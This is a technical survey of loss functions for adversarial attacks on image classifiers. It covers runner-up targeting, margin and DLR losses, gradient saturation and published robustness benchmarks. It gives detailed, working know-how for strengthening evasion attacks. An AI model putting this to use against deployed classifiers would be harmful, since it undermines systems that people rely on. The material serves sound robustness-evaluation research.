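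Here the untargeted gradient moves the input towards nine classes at once, with more weight on whichever of them scores highest as the attack proceeds. Targeting the runner-up fixes one class from the start. Which is better can't be determined from the algebra alone, because it depends on which class boundaries lie within the attacker's limit.

### The sign of the step

Write ŷ for the class that the model predicts for the unaltered input, as before, and r for the runner-up. The runner-up takes the label's place in the formula, but it is a target, so the attack must lower its loss:

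x^(t+1) = Π( x^t − α · sign(∇ₓL(x^t, r)) )

An ordinary untargeted attack puts a plus sign in front of the step, but using the runner-up as the label requires a minus sign. With the plus sign, the attack raises the runner-up's loss, which pushes the predicted class's logit up and the runner-up's down. **The wrong sign makes the model more certain of its current prediction.** In the example with four invented pixels, the correct step narrows the logit gap by 8α and the wrong one widens it by the same amount.

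The mistake is easy to miss because the attack appears to be working. The gradient is large, the pixels change, and the loss rises at every step, from about 18 in the example, as it should in an untargeted attack. Hardly any predictions change, so the model looks robust. Comparing the logit gap before and after one small step is a simple test, because a correct step shrinks the gap. The error is especially likely when attack code takes a label and has a separate setting for targeted attacks, because a user can supply the runner-up and forget to turn on the setting.

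Published attacks lower the target's loss, but their sign conventions differ, so a formula copied from one into another can end up with the wrong sign. Kurakin and colleagues target the least likely class and step along the sign of the negative gradient. Yu and colleagues keep the plus sign in the update and put a minus in front of the loss. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) uses one update rule, with a positive step size when the loss is for the model's own prediction and a negative one when it is for a chosen target. *FDA* (2019) separates "most-likely" attacks, which maximise the loss of the predicted class, from "least-likely" attacks, which minimise the loss of the least likely class.

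In Ozbulak and colleagues' comparison, the update for sign steps has the required minus sign. The general version of that update has a plus sign and leaves the details to an unspecified function, so the reader has to supply the minus.

The closest precedent for using the runner-up is *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018), which attacks images in order to train on them. The attack lowers the loss for the "most confusing" class, which is the class with the lowest loss apart from the true one, instead of raising the loss for the true class. The most confusing class is the runner-up if the model classifies the original image correctly, but if the model is wrong, it is the predicted class, and lowering its loss strengthens the existing error. An attacker who wants to change predictions without knowing the true labels must therefore exclude the predicted class instead of the true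 one.

### Fixing the target or recomputing it

The version with a fixed target runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered input and record the predicted class ŷ and the runner-up r.
2. Start from the unaltered input or from a random point within the limit.
3. Compute the logits at the current input, the cross-entropy L(x^t, r) and its input gradient.
4. Take a step against the sign of the gradient and project the result back into the allowed set.
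5. Stop if the predicted class is no longer ŷ. Otherwise, repeat the last two steps until the budget of steps runs out.

An input pushed toward the runner-up class r may cross into another class first, which is equally good for an attacker who only wants to change the prediction.

The other version chooses the target again at every step, as the class with the largest logit apart from the original prediction ŷ. If the attack moves the logits from 20, 2 and −5 to 9, 10 and −5, the prediction changes and the original class now ranks second. A rule that excluded the current prediction instead of ŷ would then target the original class, and could restore the original prediction at the next step. Stopping at the first change avoids this problem, but code that runs a whole batch of images for a fixed number of steps may not stop.

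Recomputing the runner-up after each step helps when another class overtakes it. If the original target is the second class and the logits have reached 12, 5 and 7, switching to the third class reduces the gap from 7 to 5. Often the target won't change, because each step raises the logit of the class in second place. The attack can therefore use all its steps on a class with a distant boundary and never try a lower-ranked class that is easier to reach.

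*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) handles this by keeping the target fixed within each run and changing it between runs. Its MultiTargeted attack targets each wrong class in turn, or only the few with the largest logits to save time. It divides the restarts among the targets to keep the total computation comparable with ordinary PGD, so with 20 restarts and nine wrong classes, each class gets two runs. If the list is restricted to the top class and the predicted class is used as the label, the attack is the same as the fixed runner-up attack, apart from the choice of loss.

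*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* defines the attacker's best case as trying every class and keeping the easiest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the study sampled 100 targets per image instead of trying them all. The runner-up class is a guess at the easiest target, and attacking it takes only one run. The study also notes that the best case needs no perturbation for images the classifier already gets wrong. An attacker who counts changed predictions doesn't get these automatic successes, because the attack must move every image out of the class the classifier first predicted.

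### After the target has won

The targeted gradient fades as well, but on the other side of the boundary. Its total weight is 1 − p_r, which approaches zero once the model is confident in the target. The table shows the weight of ∇ₓ(z_2 − z_1) under each loss as an attack moves from one side to the other, ignoring all classes but the original prediction (class 1) and the runner-up (class 2):

| z_1 − z_2 | Raising the loss of class 1 | Lowering the loss of class 2 |
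|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.000000015 | 0.999999985 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| −18 | 0.999999985 | 0.000000015 |

Ozbulak and colleagues describe the same process in three stages. The gradient is at full strength while the model is confident in another class, shrinks while no class reaches 0.9, and tends to zero once the target class does. Attacks do reach the third stage. The researchers used iterated sign steps against a ResNet-50 to make 1,000 adversarial examples from ImageNet images, and most ended up in the target class, with an average confidence above 0.9.

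They also point out that taking the sign doesn't help once the computer has rounded the gradient to zero. They say this happens at about 10⁻⁸ in single precision, but the limits are the same as for the predicted class's loss, so in standard code the whole gradient becomes zero only once the target's logit leads by about 87 to 104.

None of this matters to an attacker who stops when the prediction changes, and the fading helps an attacker who wants one perturbation to work on many images. Uncertain and already flipped images dominate the summed gradient under the untargeted loss, but confident images keep their full weight with runner-up targets. In the earlier example of 999 confident images and one uncertain cat photograph, each confident image would have a weight of almost 1 and the cat photograph 0.88. An image's weight would fall once it was confidently classified as its target. The images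 may have different runner-ups, though, so their gradients can still conflict.

The fading does matter when the attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate and then uses it against another model. The victim's boundaries are in slightly different places, so it helps to push the input well past the surrogate's boundary. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) finds that under cross-entropy the target's lead over the other logits grows quickly and then levels off, and proposes adjusting the logits so that the lead keeps growing. *S$^4$ST* (2024) describes a simpler remedy from Zhao and colleagues, who drop the softmax and maximise the target's logit directly. As the table shows, the original class has a weight near 1 once the prediction has changed, so the attacker can also switch to raising that class's loss at that point.

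### The margin loss

Several other objectives avoid the vanishing gradient without descending the runner-up's cross-entropy. The next table shows which way each objective pushes the logits 20, 2 and −5. The attack increases every objective in the table, so the runner-up's cross-entropy appears with a minus sign.

| Objective | Predicted | Runner-up | Third | Class to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
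| Cross-entropy of ŷ | −1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | Label |
| Minus the cross-entropy of r | −1 | 1 | −1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | Target |
| Margin loss | −1 | 1 | 0 | Label |
| DLR loss | −0.011 | 0.040 | −0.029 | Label |
| Cross-entropy of ŷ, logits divided by 18 | −0.021 | 0.013 | 0.009 | Label |
| Second-largest logit | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |

The margin loss, also called the Carlini-Wagner loss, is the largest logit among the other classes minus the label's logit:

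M(x, y) = max_(i≠y) z_i − z_y

The margin loss is negative while the model predicts y and positive once another class has overtaken it. Croce and Hein count this direct link to the classifier's decision as an advantage over the cross-entropy. An attacker without true labels sets y to the pseudo-label ŷ. The loss then subtracts the logit of ŷ from the largest logit among the other classes. At the unaltered input, this equals minus the logit gap, or −18 in the example. Because the maximum is taken again at every step, the margin loss automatically updates the target class.

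The margin loss is also exactly the difference between two cross-entropies. Both contain the same term, the logarithm of the sum of all exponentials, which cancels:

L(x, ŷ) − L(x, r) = z_r − z_ŷ

*You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) uses this identity for targeted attacks without access to gradients. The attacks raise the target's logit minus the true class's, or minus the largest other logit if the true class is unknown. At the start of an attack that targets the runner-up, the largest other logit is the predicted class's, so the objective equals the margin loss with ŷ as its label.

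By the identity, raising the margin means raising the loss of ŷ and lowering that of r at the same time. In the table of weights above, the two columns add up to 1 in every row, so the margin loss keeps its full gradient on both sides of the boundary. While the model is confident in ŷ, nearly all of that gradient comes from the runner-up's loss, so attacks using the margin loss and the runner-up's cross-entropy take practically the same steps. Their steps differ near the boundary, where the gradient of the runner-up's cross-entropy weakens and also pushes down any third class with a noticeable probability.

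Some versions of the margin loss are designed to have zero gradient beyond a chosen margin. Ozbulak and colleagues give the targeted form max(max_(i≠t) z_i − z_t, −κ), which an attacker minimises. This loss is constant once z_t exceeds every other z_i by at least κ, so κ determines how far past the boundary the attack goes.

The sign can go wrong here too. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) tests groups of networks, each with its own softmax, and replaces the softmax outputs with the logits in case saturation was hiding weaknesses. It defines the margin as the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and descends it. This is the same attack as ascending M, but the formula uses t for the correct class, which usually stands for the target elsewhere.

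### The DLR loss

The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by 1,000 multiplies its gradient by 1,000, which a sign step ignores but a penalty or a sum over images doesn't. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient of the margin loss as well. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides one logit difference by another. Writing z_(1), z_(2) and so on for the logits in descending order at the current input, it is

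DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

With y = ŷ, the loss in the example is −18/25 = −0.72, and multiplying all the logits by a positive constant does not change it. The loss lies between −1 and 0 as long as the model predicts ŷ.

The denominator also depends on the input, which gives the loss a different direction from the margin loss. Differentiating the ratio shows that it pushes the runner-up up and divides the downward push between the predicted class and the third. The predicted class's share is

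(z_(2) − z_(3)) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

In the example, the predicted class receives only 7/25, or 28%, of the downward push. If the third logit were 1.9 instead of −5, its share would be below 1%, and the step would mainly separate the runner-up from the third class. Croce and Hein explain that the denominator favors points where the top two logits are equal and the third is lower. Treating the denominator as a constant during backpropagation gives the direction of the margin loss instead.

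The targeted version names the target explicitly:

Targeted-DLR(x, y, t) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The targeted DLR loss needs a label, a target and at least four classes. An attacker without true labels can use the predicted class ŷ as the label and the runner-up r as the target. With the original denominator, targeting the third-ranked class would make the numerator and denominator the same difference, so the ratio would be stuck at −1 and its gradient would be zero. The changed denominator prevents this. Croce and Hein's standard set of attacks runs this loss against nine targets per image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

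### Dividing the logits

Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax keeps the untargeted cross-entropy and its label, and an attacker without true labels again uses ŷ. The loss that Yu and colleagues build on divides each image's logits by its own gap and multiplies them by a number T:

L_T(x, y) = cross-entropy of the logits T · z / Δ, with label y

The program treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Before an attack succeeds, the gap after rescaling is always T. The original version used T = 1, chosen by experiment. Yu and colleagues instead derive T by minimizing rounding errors relative to the runner-up's term. This means maximizing T · (1 − p_1), with p_1 computed from the rescaled logits. With two classes, this expression is T / (1 + e^T), which peaks at about T = 1.28, and T = 1 reaches 97% of the peak. If nine classes tie for second place, the peak moves to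 about T = 2.1.

Rescaling the logits restores the gradient's size but spreads it across more classes. Suppose a ten-class network outputs one logit of 20, one of 2 and eight of −5. At the original scale, the runner-up has 99% of the probability outside the top class. After division by 18, which corresponds to T = 1, it has 16%, and the other eight classes share 84%. With T = 5, the runner-up would have 47%. Rescaling and targeting the runner-up both give a usable gradient, but in this example rescaling at T = 1 pushes towards nine classes with fairly similar weights, while the runner-up's loss pushes towards one.

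### The second-largest logit alone

The one objective in the table that needs neither a label nor a target comes from research on hyperbolic networks, which compute in a curved space that suits hierarchical data. Besides the cross-entropy, van Spengler, Zahálka and Mettes (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks*, consider raising the second-largest logit:

J(x) = the largest logit among all classes except the currently predicted one

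The plus sign is correct because the attack increases J, which is a logit and not a loss. The current prediction acts as a hidden pseudo-label because the formula must exclude that class. The formula ranks the classes at the current input, so a multi-step attack would turn back towards the original class after succeeding. This doesn't affect the single-step attacks that van Spengler and colleagues used to compare the objectives.

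Raising the runner-up's logit does not hold down the predicted class's logit, so a sign step leaves the gap between them unchanged on the four invented pixels. Untargeted cross-entropy has the same flaw once the predicted class's gradient entry has rounded to zero. Apart from the tiny entries for other classes, the two gradients then point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is much smaller. Van Spengler and colleagues also consider lowering the largest logit, which ignores the runner-up. On the same four pixels, this narrows the gap by 6α, compared with 8α for the margin loss.

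Ozbulak and colleagues also expect minimizing the target class's cross-entropy to change the prediction sooner than raising the target's logit alone. While the model is confident in another class, each cross-entropy step raises the target's logit and lowers that other class's logit.

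## What experiments show about the choice of objective

Most published comparisons of attack objectives use true labels, but many of their results also hold for an attacker who has none. Robust accuracy depends only on images that the classifier gets right before the attack, and for those images the true label is the predicted class. An attack that treats each image separately therefore works the same with predicted labels as with true ones. The results don't carry over to images that the classifier gets wrong before the attack, or to attacks that add up gradients over many images.

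The experiments bear on three separate claims: that an attacker should stop using the label's cross-entropy, that fixing a target class helps, and that the runner-up is the best target. The margin and DLR losses are relevant to all three. They replace the cross-entropy and raise whichever wrong-class logit is currently largest, without fixing a target.

### Replacing the label's cross-entropy

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran APGD with three losses on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with the cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. On networks trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference. The cross-entropy was more effective than the DLR loss in all nine tests on defences that add randomness to the classifier, leaving accuracy 0.6 to 5.4 points lower.

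*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) proposes the MIFPE loss, short for "minimizing the impact of floating-point errors". It is the rescaled cross-entropy of the previous section with T = 1, so the rescaled logit gap is always 1.

Yu and Xu ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 40 robust networks, with the same momentum and step sizes throughout. The table shows robust accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 networks, at ε = 8/255 or 0.031. The last column gives the lowest accuracy reported for each network on RobustBench, from attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

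| Network | Logit gaps | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | Mostly thousands | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | Below 1 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | Up to about 10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| YOPO | Not reported | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.19% | 44.83% |

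Most gaps in the level-set network, whose logits Croce and Hein divided by constants, are far above the single-precision underflow limit of 104. The margin loss removes nearly all of the 39-point error on this network. While a model is confident, an attack that uses the margin loss takes practically the same steps as one that lowers the runner-up's cross-entropy. This result is therefore good indirect evidence that the runner-up remedy works on a saturated classifier with ten classes.

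The margin loss improves on the cross-entropy less reliably for the other networks, which have no underflow. It beat the cross-entropy on only 26 of the 40 networks, while MIFPE beat both on all 40. On the CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ limit, excluding the level-set network, MIFPE beat the cross-entropy by 0.9 to 7.6 points.

The loss mattered more than the other settings. On TRADES, momentum and a shrinking step size together lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points, whereas switching from cross-entropy to MIFPE lowered it by about 2 points.

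### Rounding or direction

Yu and Xu attribute MIFPE's gains to smaller floating-point errors. This is clearly right for the level-set network, but their own experiment with number formats makes it doubtful for the other networks. Ordinary PGD with the cross-entropy left TRADES with nearly the same accuracy in half, single and double precision, although rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in double precision than in single. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision is not a practical fix. The result also suggests that rounding was not weakening the attack much on this network, because double precision should otherwise have made the attack stronger.

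Rescaling also shifts weight between the wrong classes, as the previous section showed, and this changes the gradient's direction even in exact arithmetic. Suppose a ten-class network starts with logits of 5 for the predicted class, 1 for the runner-up and −1 for each of the other eight. After some steps, the logits are 5, 4.9 and eight times 3. The table gives the runner-up's share of the total weight:

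| Logits | Cross-entropy | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 and eight times −1 | 48% | 17% |
| 5, 4.9 and eight times 3 | 46% | Nearly 100% |

In this example, MIFPE spreads the attack over all nine wrong classes while the boundary is far away and concentrates on the runner-up once the boundary is close. Plain cross-entropy still gives more than half its weight to the other eight wrong classes when the boundary is close.

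This would explain another of Yu and Xu's observations. They looked at images on which the cross-entropy failed against TRADES and MIFPE succeeded. Under the cross-entropy, the gap fell close to zero within a few steps and then stayed positive, while under MIFPE it kept falling until the prediction changed. They attribute the failure to rounding errors near the boundary, but an attack that pushes towards too many classes could stall in the same place.

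Another of their experiments seems to favour using many classes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes. They multiplied the logits until the exponentials of the lower-ranked classes underflowed, which removed those classes from the gradient, and found that the attack was stronger when more classes remained. But removing more classes takes a larger multiplier, which also widens the gap between the top two logits. That alone can round the predicted class's gradient entry to zero and spoil the gradient's direction.

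The 2025 successor, T-MIFPE, recomputes T from the current logits before every step, using the derivation from the previous section. Yu and colleagues tested it on 30 networks. Its largest gain over MIFPE was 0.19 points, and it did slightly worse than MIFPE on both ImageNet networks. GAMA-PGD, an older attack, also beat it on those two networks and on two of the three CIFAR-100 networks. Improving T therefore added almost nothing, which again suggests that rounding did not limit MIFPE.

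The comparison with the older losses is less reliable. Yu and colleagues' scores for the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses match the 2023 scores to the second decimal in the rows the studies share, even though the studies use different step-size schedules. Yu and colleagues may have copied these scores instead of rerunning the attacks.

### The probability margin and a million unlabelled images

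Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, measure the margin in probabilities instead of logits:

PM(x, y) = max_(i≠y) p_i − p_y

The gradient of the probability margin is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients. It raises the label's cross-entropy with weight p_y, the label's probability, and lowers the runner-up's cross-entropy with weight p_max, the runner-up's probability. Any third class j is pushed up by (p_y − p_max) · p_j. This push shrinks to zero as the runner-up's probability approaches the label's, so the probability margin, like MIFPE, pushes up several classes at first and only one by the end.

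Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 of the highest-ranked networks on RobustBench, with 100 steps and the benchmark's usual limits. On every network, it reduced robust accuracy further than the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses did. Its lead over the best of those three was mostly 0.1 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet. The ordinary margin loss beat the cross-entropy on 8 of the 11 ImageNet networks and the DLR loss on only 3.

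They also changed the balance between the loss's two terms. Multiplying the runner-up's probability by 1.5 weakened the attack on all six networks they tried, by 0.07 to 0.44 points. Multiplying it by 0.75 left the attack equally strong or made it very slightly stronger.

**The probability margin does not solve the problem of saturation.** For the logits 20, 2 and −5, its two largest gradient entries are about −3 × 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁸, only twice those of the cross-entropy. When the model is nearly certain, p_max − p_y stays almost exactly −1 whatever the attacker does. Xie and colleagues would not have seen this problem in their networks, because robust networks of this kind tend to be underconfident. An attacker who picks the loss with the best benchmark scores could therefore pick one that fails on a saturated classifier.

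In the same study, Xie and colleagues attacked the five highest-ranked ImageNet networks using pictures that have no ImageNet labels. They removed broken, empty and unusual images from CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and kept one million. They used each network's prediction on the unaltered image in place of a true label and counted an attack as successful if the prediction changed.

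The next table gives the flip rates, apparently for a random subset of 10,000 pictures. The last column is for AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | Probability margin | MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.3% | 80.9% | 82.6% | 83.3% | 83.7% |
| Mixing | 70.5% | 80.9% | 81.7% | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 79.7% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
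| ConvNeXt-L+CS | 77.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% | 81.9% | 82.4% |
| Swin-B | 77.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 83.5% |

With predicted labels, the cross-entropy was the weakest of these objectives, or tied for weakest, on every network. Replacing it with the margin loss raised the flip rate by about 10 percentage points on Mixing, which combines several classifiers, by 5 points on Swin-B and by less than 2 on the rest. On the full million pictures, an attack that uses the probability margin in two stages had a flip rate 3.6 to 11.9 points higher than PGD with the cross-entropy.

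Of the published experiments, this one most closely matches an attack without labels, but it probably provides little evidence about overconfidence. The same networks kept more than 59% of their predictions on ImageNet's own images and less than 19% on the web pictures. Many of the web pictures show things that fit none of the 1,000 classes, and a robust network is unlikely to be near-certain about them.

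### Nine fixed targets or one moving one

AutoAttack runs the targeted DLR loss once for each of the nine wrong classes with the largest logits on the original image, whereas the untargeted version follows the current runner-up. Croce and Hein compared nine such runs with five untargeted runs from different random starts. The targeted runs left accuracy 0.4 to 12.5 points lower than the untargeted runs did on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks. On six of nine MNIST networks, the untargeted runs left accuracy lower, by up to 1.4 points.

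The table shows separately how much attacks gain from replacing the cross-entropy and from using fixed targets. The CIFAR-10 networks are named after their creators, and Atzmon's is the level-set network.

| Network | Cross-entropy, one run | Untargeted DLR, five runs | Targeted DLR, nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang et al. | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon et al. | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
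| Kim and Wang | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| Mądry et al. | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |

On the first two networks, replacing the cross-entropy with another loss accounts for nearly all of the attack's improvement, and fixed targets add little. On Kim and Wang's network, fixed targets improve the attack more than the change of loss does. On Mądry and colleagues' network, a single run with the cross-entropy works better than five runs that follow the runner-up class.

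Part of the gain may come from the extra computation, since nine runs take more than five, and part from variety, since the nine runs head in different directions. Al-Najjar and Jelasity therefore asked whether a single untargeted attack could match the targeted ones in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026).

Their simplest change concerns only the start of the attack. APGD computes one gradient before its main loop begins. Al-Najjar and Jelasity take this gradient from the cross-entropy and use the untargeted DLR loss for the rest, a combination they call Variant A. Variant A+ adds a few steps with a different objective at the beginning of the main loop. Variant B reverses Variant A by starting with the DLR loss and continuing with the cross-entropy. These are the robust accuracies for three WRN-28-10 networks at ε = 8/255, after 100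 steps and a single start:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 68.27% | 37.43% |
| Untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 66.21% | 32.52% |
| Variant B | 69.55% | 67.51% | 36.45% |
| Variant A | 67.67% | 65.11% | 31.44% |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 64.72% | 31.40% |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 64.02% | 31.28% |

Variant A+ came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on eleven of twelve networks and within 0.7 points on the other, the SVHN network, which classifies photographed house numbers. In the eight comparisons with a single start, it took 12% to 20% as long as the targeted attack. Without a fixed target, Variant A+ therefore achieved most of the targeted attack's gain over an ordinary untargeted attack.

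Variant A+'s extra steps are informative about the runner-up. They use the targeted DLR loss for the class ranked tenth, with the sign reversed, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe them as pushing the image away from that class. With the label still on top, the quantity they increase is

(z_y − z_(10)) / (z_y − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

Differentiating this ratio shows that the steps lower the label's logit and the tenth-ranked logit, and raise the third- and fourth-ranked logits. The runner-up's logit doesn't appear in the formula. An attack whose objective leaves out the runner-up for the first few steps thus ends up stronger than one whose objective includes it from the start.

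Variant A, Variant A+, MIFPE and the probability margin all let several classes compete early on and concentrate on the leading one later. The evidence for this pattern comes only from robust networks. On a saturated classifier, Variant A's first gradient would be zero or distorted, wasting the first step.

Forcing a classifier to predict one chosen class is harder than causing any error. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) attacked ImageNet classifiers without access to their weights. They computed perturbations on a group of surrogate models and adjusted each surrogate's influence according to the victim's responses. Forcing a chosen class took three queries per image on average for a success rate above 90%, while causing any error took one or two queries for a success rate above 99%. The added difficulty doesn't apply to an attacker who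 uses the runner-up class only to set the direction of the perturbation and accepts any change of prediction.

Cai and colleagues also found that cross-entropy and the margin loss performed about equally well in their attacks. The algebra in the previous section gives reason to expect this for the targeted attacks, because cross-entropy toward a target class has little of the weakness that the margin loss corrects.

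### Does the target's rank matter?

There is much less evidence on how the target's rank affects the attack. AutoAttack's nine targets include the original runner-up, but the published scores don't show which target succeeded on which image. On ImageNet, one network's accuracy was 32.0% under the untargeted DLR loss and 27.7% under the nine targeted runs, which tried only 9 of the 999 wrong classes. So at least some useful targets rank near the top. The result doesn't show whether the runner-up alone would have been enough, since the gain could come from keeping any target fixed.

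Wang and Zhang's defence, Bilateral Adversarial Training, uses one-step attacks that start from a random point and target the most confusing class. To prevent label leaking and misleading gradients, they chose this target instead of the least likely class, which Kurakin and colleagues had used. They report that the random start and the target together were enough to match the robustness of training with many-step attacks.

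The full defence also moved some of each training label's weight from the true class to the others, giving the most confusing class the smallest share. Wang and Zhang reported that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 63.7% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, compared with 47.2% for ordinary adversarial training.

Croce and Hein later tested two networks from this defence, along with one from Mądry and colleagues:

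| Attack | First bilateral network | Second bilateral network | Mądry et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reported by creators | 58.6% | 66.9% | 47.04% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 59.09% | 69.62% | 44.75% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 40.33% | 36.58% | 46.03% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 33.61% | 29.73% | 44.28% |
| AutoAttack | 29.35% | 26.93% | 44.04% |

The defence that had looked better than ordinary adversarial training turned out to be much worse. Attacks on the cross-entropy had made its robust accuracy look 30 to 43 percentage points too high.

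The altered labels are the more likely cause. They resemble label smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues found could make a network trained on one-step attacks look far more robust than it was. Croce and Hein did not test a version with ordinary labels, so their scores don't show whether the choice of target contributed. Wang and Zhang targeted the runner-up class to train networks, not to compare attacks, so their defence doesn't show how well that target works for an attacker.

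### Gradients added up over many images

Wang and Zhang also measured the squared length of the input gradient on CIFAR-10's test images, using the cross-entropy of the true label. The averages differ enormously between images that a network gets right and images that it gets wrong:

| Network | Correct images | Wrong images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.6 | 7,400 | 395 |
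| Adversarial training | 0.4 | 28.9 | 3.8 |

These averages imply that the ordinary network misclassified about 5% of the images, and that these accounted for about 94% of the total. For the adversarially trained network, about 12% of the images accounted for roughly 90% of the total.

An attacker who uses predicted labels loses these large gradients, which supports the explanation suggested earlier for why the Distribution Invading Attack is weak with such labels.

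The remaining gradients are also very uneven. Among correctly classified images, the ordinary network's squared gradient lengths ranged from 3 × 10⁻³² to 7,000, with the largest about 300 times the average. A sum of these gradients mostly reflects the few images about which the network is uncertain. Squared lengths don't show whether the gradients point the same way, so they are only a rough guide to each image's influence. Still, the same imbalance should affect graph attacks such as Mettack, which add up losses over pseudo-labelled nodes. Runner-up targets would even out the weights in such a sum at the start, but none of these experiments tested this.

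### The missing test

None of these studies compares using the runner-up in the objective with using the predicted class when the classifier is overconfident and the attacker lacks the true labels. This comparison seems to be missing from the literature. The level-set network is saturated, but its tests use margin losses and count only correctly classified images. The tests on web pictures use only predicted labels, but the networks are robust. Mahmood and colleagues' ballot classifiers are saturated but have just two classes, so there is only one possible target.

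A suitable test could start with a single ordinary network and rescale its logits by several constants, as Croce and Hein did, to give typical gaps of, say, 5, 30, 60 and 150. The attacker would see only the network's outputs and gradients, and would run PGD with the same limit, steps and starting points for each of these objectives:

1. Raise the cross-entropy of the predicted class, once with standard code and once with code that keeps the predicted class's gradient entry.
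2. Lower the cross-entropy of the runner-up, fixed at the start.
3. Lower the cross-entropy of the third-ranked class, a random wrong class and the last-ranked class, in separate runs.
4. Raise the margin loss with the predicted class as the label.

The evaluator would have the true labels, report both flip rate and robust accuracy, and include an attack that raises the true label's cross-entropy for comparison. In a second round of experiments, the evaluator would search for a single perturbation that works on many images, because the size of each gradient matters most in that setting.

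The arithmetic in the earlier sections leads to specific predictions for single precision. At a gap of 5, both the standard and the corrected code should work. At 30 and 60, the standard code should weaken the attack on the predicted class, and the corrected code should restore it. At 150, both should fail completely. At large gaps, the multiplication should barely affect attacks on fixed targets, whatever the target's rank. If the runner-up then worked better as a target than the third-ranked or random class, the advantage would come from its position and not the size of its gradient. If the random class worked equally well, the benefit would come from using a target at all.

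## When the runner-up is the wrong target

A large, accurate gradient towards the runner-up helps the attack only if the runner-up is a good target. Sometimes another class is easier to reach, and sometimes changing the prediction to the runner-up is harmless or even corrects a mistake. Most of these problems also affect the margin loss, because it too pushes towards the class with the second-largest logit.

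### A lower-ranked class with a nearer boundary

The runner-up has the smallest logit gap to close, but the attacker's limit applies to pixels, and some gaps close faster than others as the pixels change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, convert logit gaps into distances. For a linear classifier that predicts ŷ, the Euclidean distance from the input to the boundary with class k is

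d_k = (z_ŷ − z_k) / ‖∇ₓ(z_k − z_ŷ)‖

The numerator is the logit gap that class k has to close. The denominator is the length of that gap's gradient, which is the most the gap can shrink per unit of distance.

For example, a runner-up with a gap of 2 and a gradient length of 1 has its boundary at a distance of 2. A third-ranked class with a gap of 3 and a gradient length of 6 has its boundary at a distance of 0.5. Under RobustBench's Euclidean limit of 0.5, an attack could just reach the third class's boundary but would get only a quarter of the way to the runner-up's.

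For an ℓ∞ limit, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries, the same sum that gives FGSM's rise in loss. The type of limit can therefore change which class is nearest. Suppose two classes both have a gap of 2. For class A, the gradient of the logit difference has a single nonzero entry of 4. For class B, it has 100 entries of 0.2:

| Class | Euclidean distance | ℓ∞ distance |
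|---|---|---|
| A | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| B | 2/2 = 1 | 2/20 = 0.1 |

Class A is nearer in Euclidean distance, but class B is five times nearer under an ℓ∞ limit. The logits alone don't show which class is nearer under either measure.

A neural network isn't linear, so DeepFool treats the distance as an estimate and keeps correcting it:

1. For every class other than the original prediction, compute the logit gap and the gradient of the logit difference at the current input.
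2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient and pick the class with the smallest result.
3. Move the input straight to that class's estimated boundary.
4. Repeat from the new point until the prediction changes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 so the input lands just beyond the boundary rather than on it. The method needs no true labels, because any change in the model's own prediction counts as a success. When applied to the logits, it also avoids softmax saturation.

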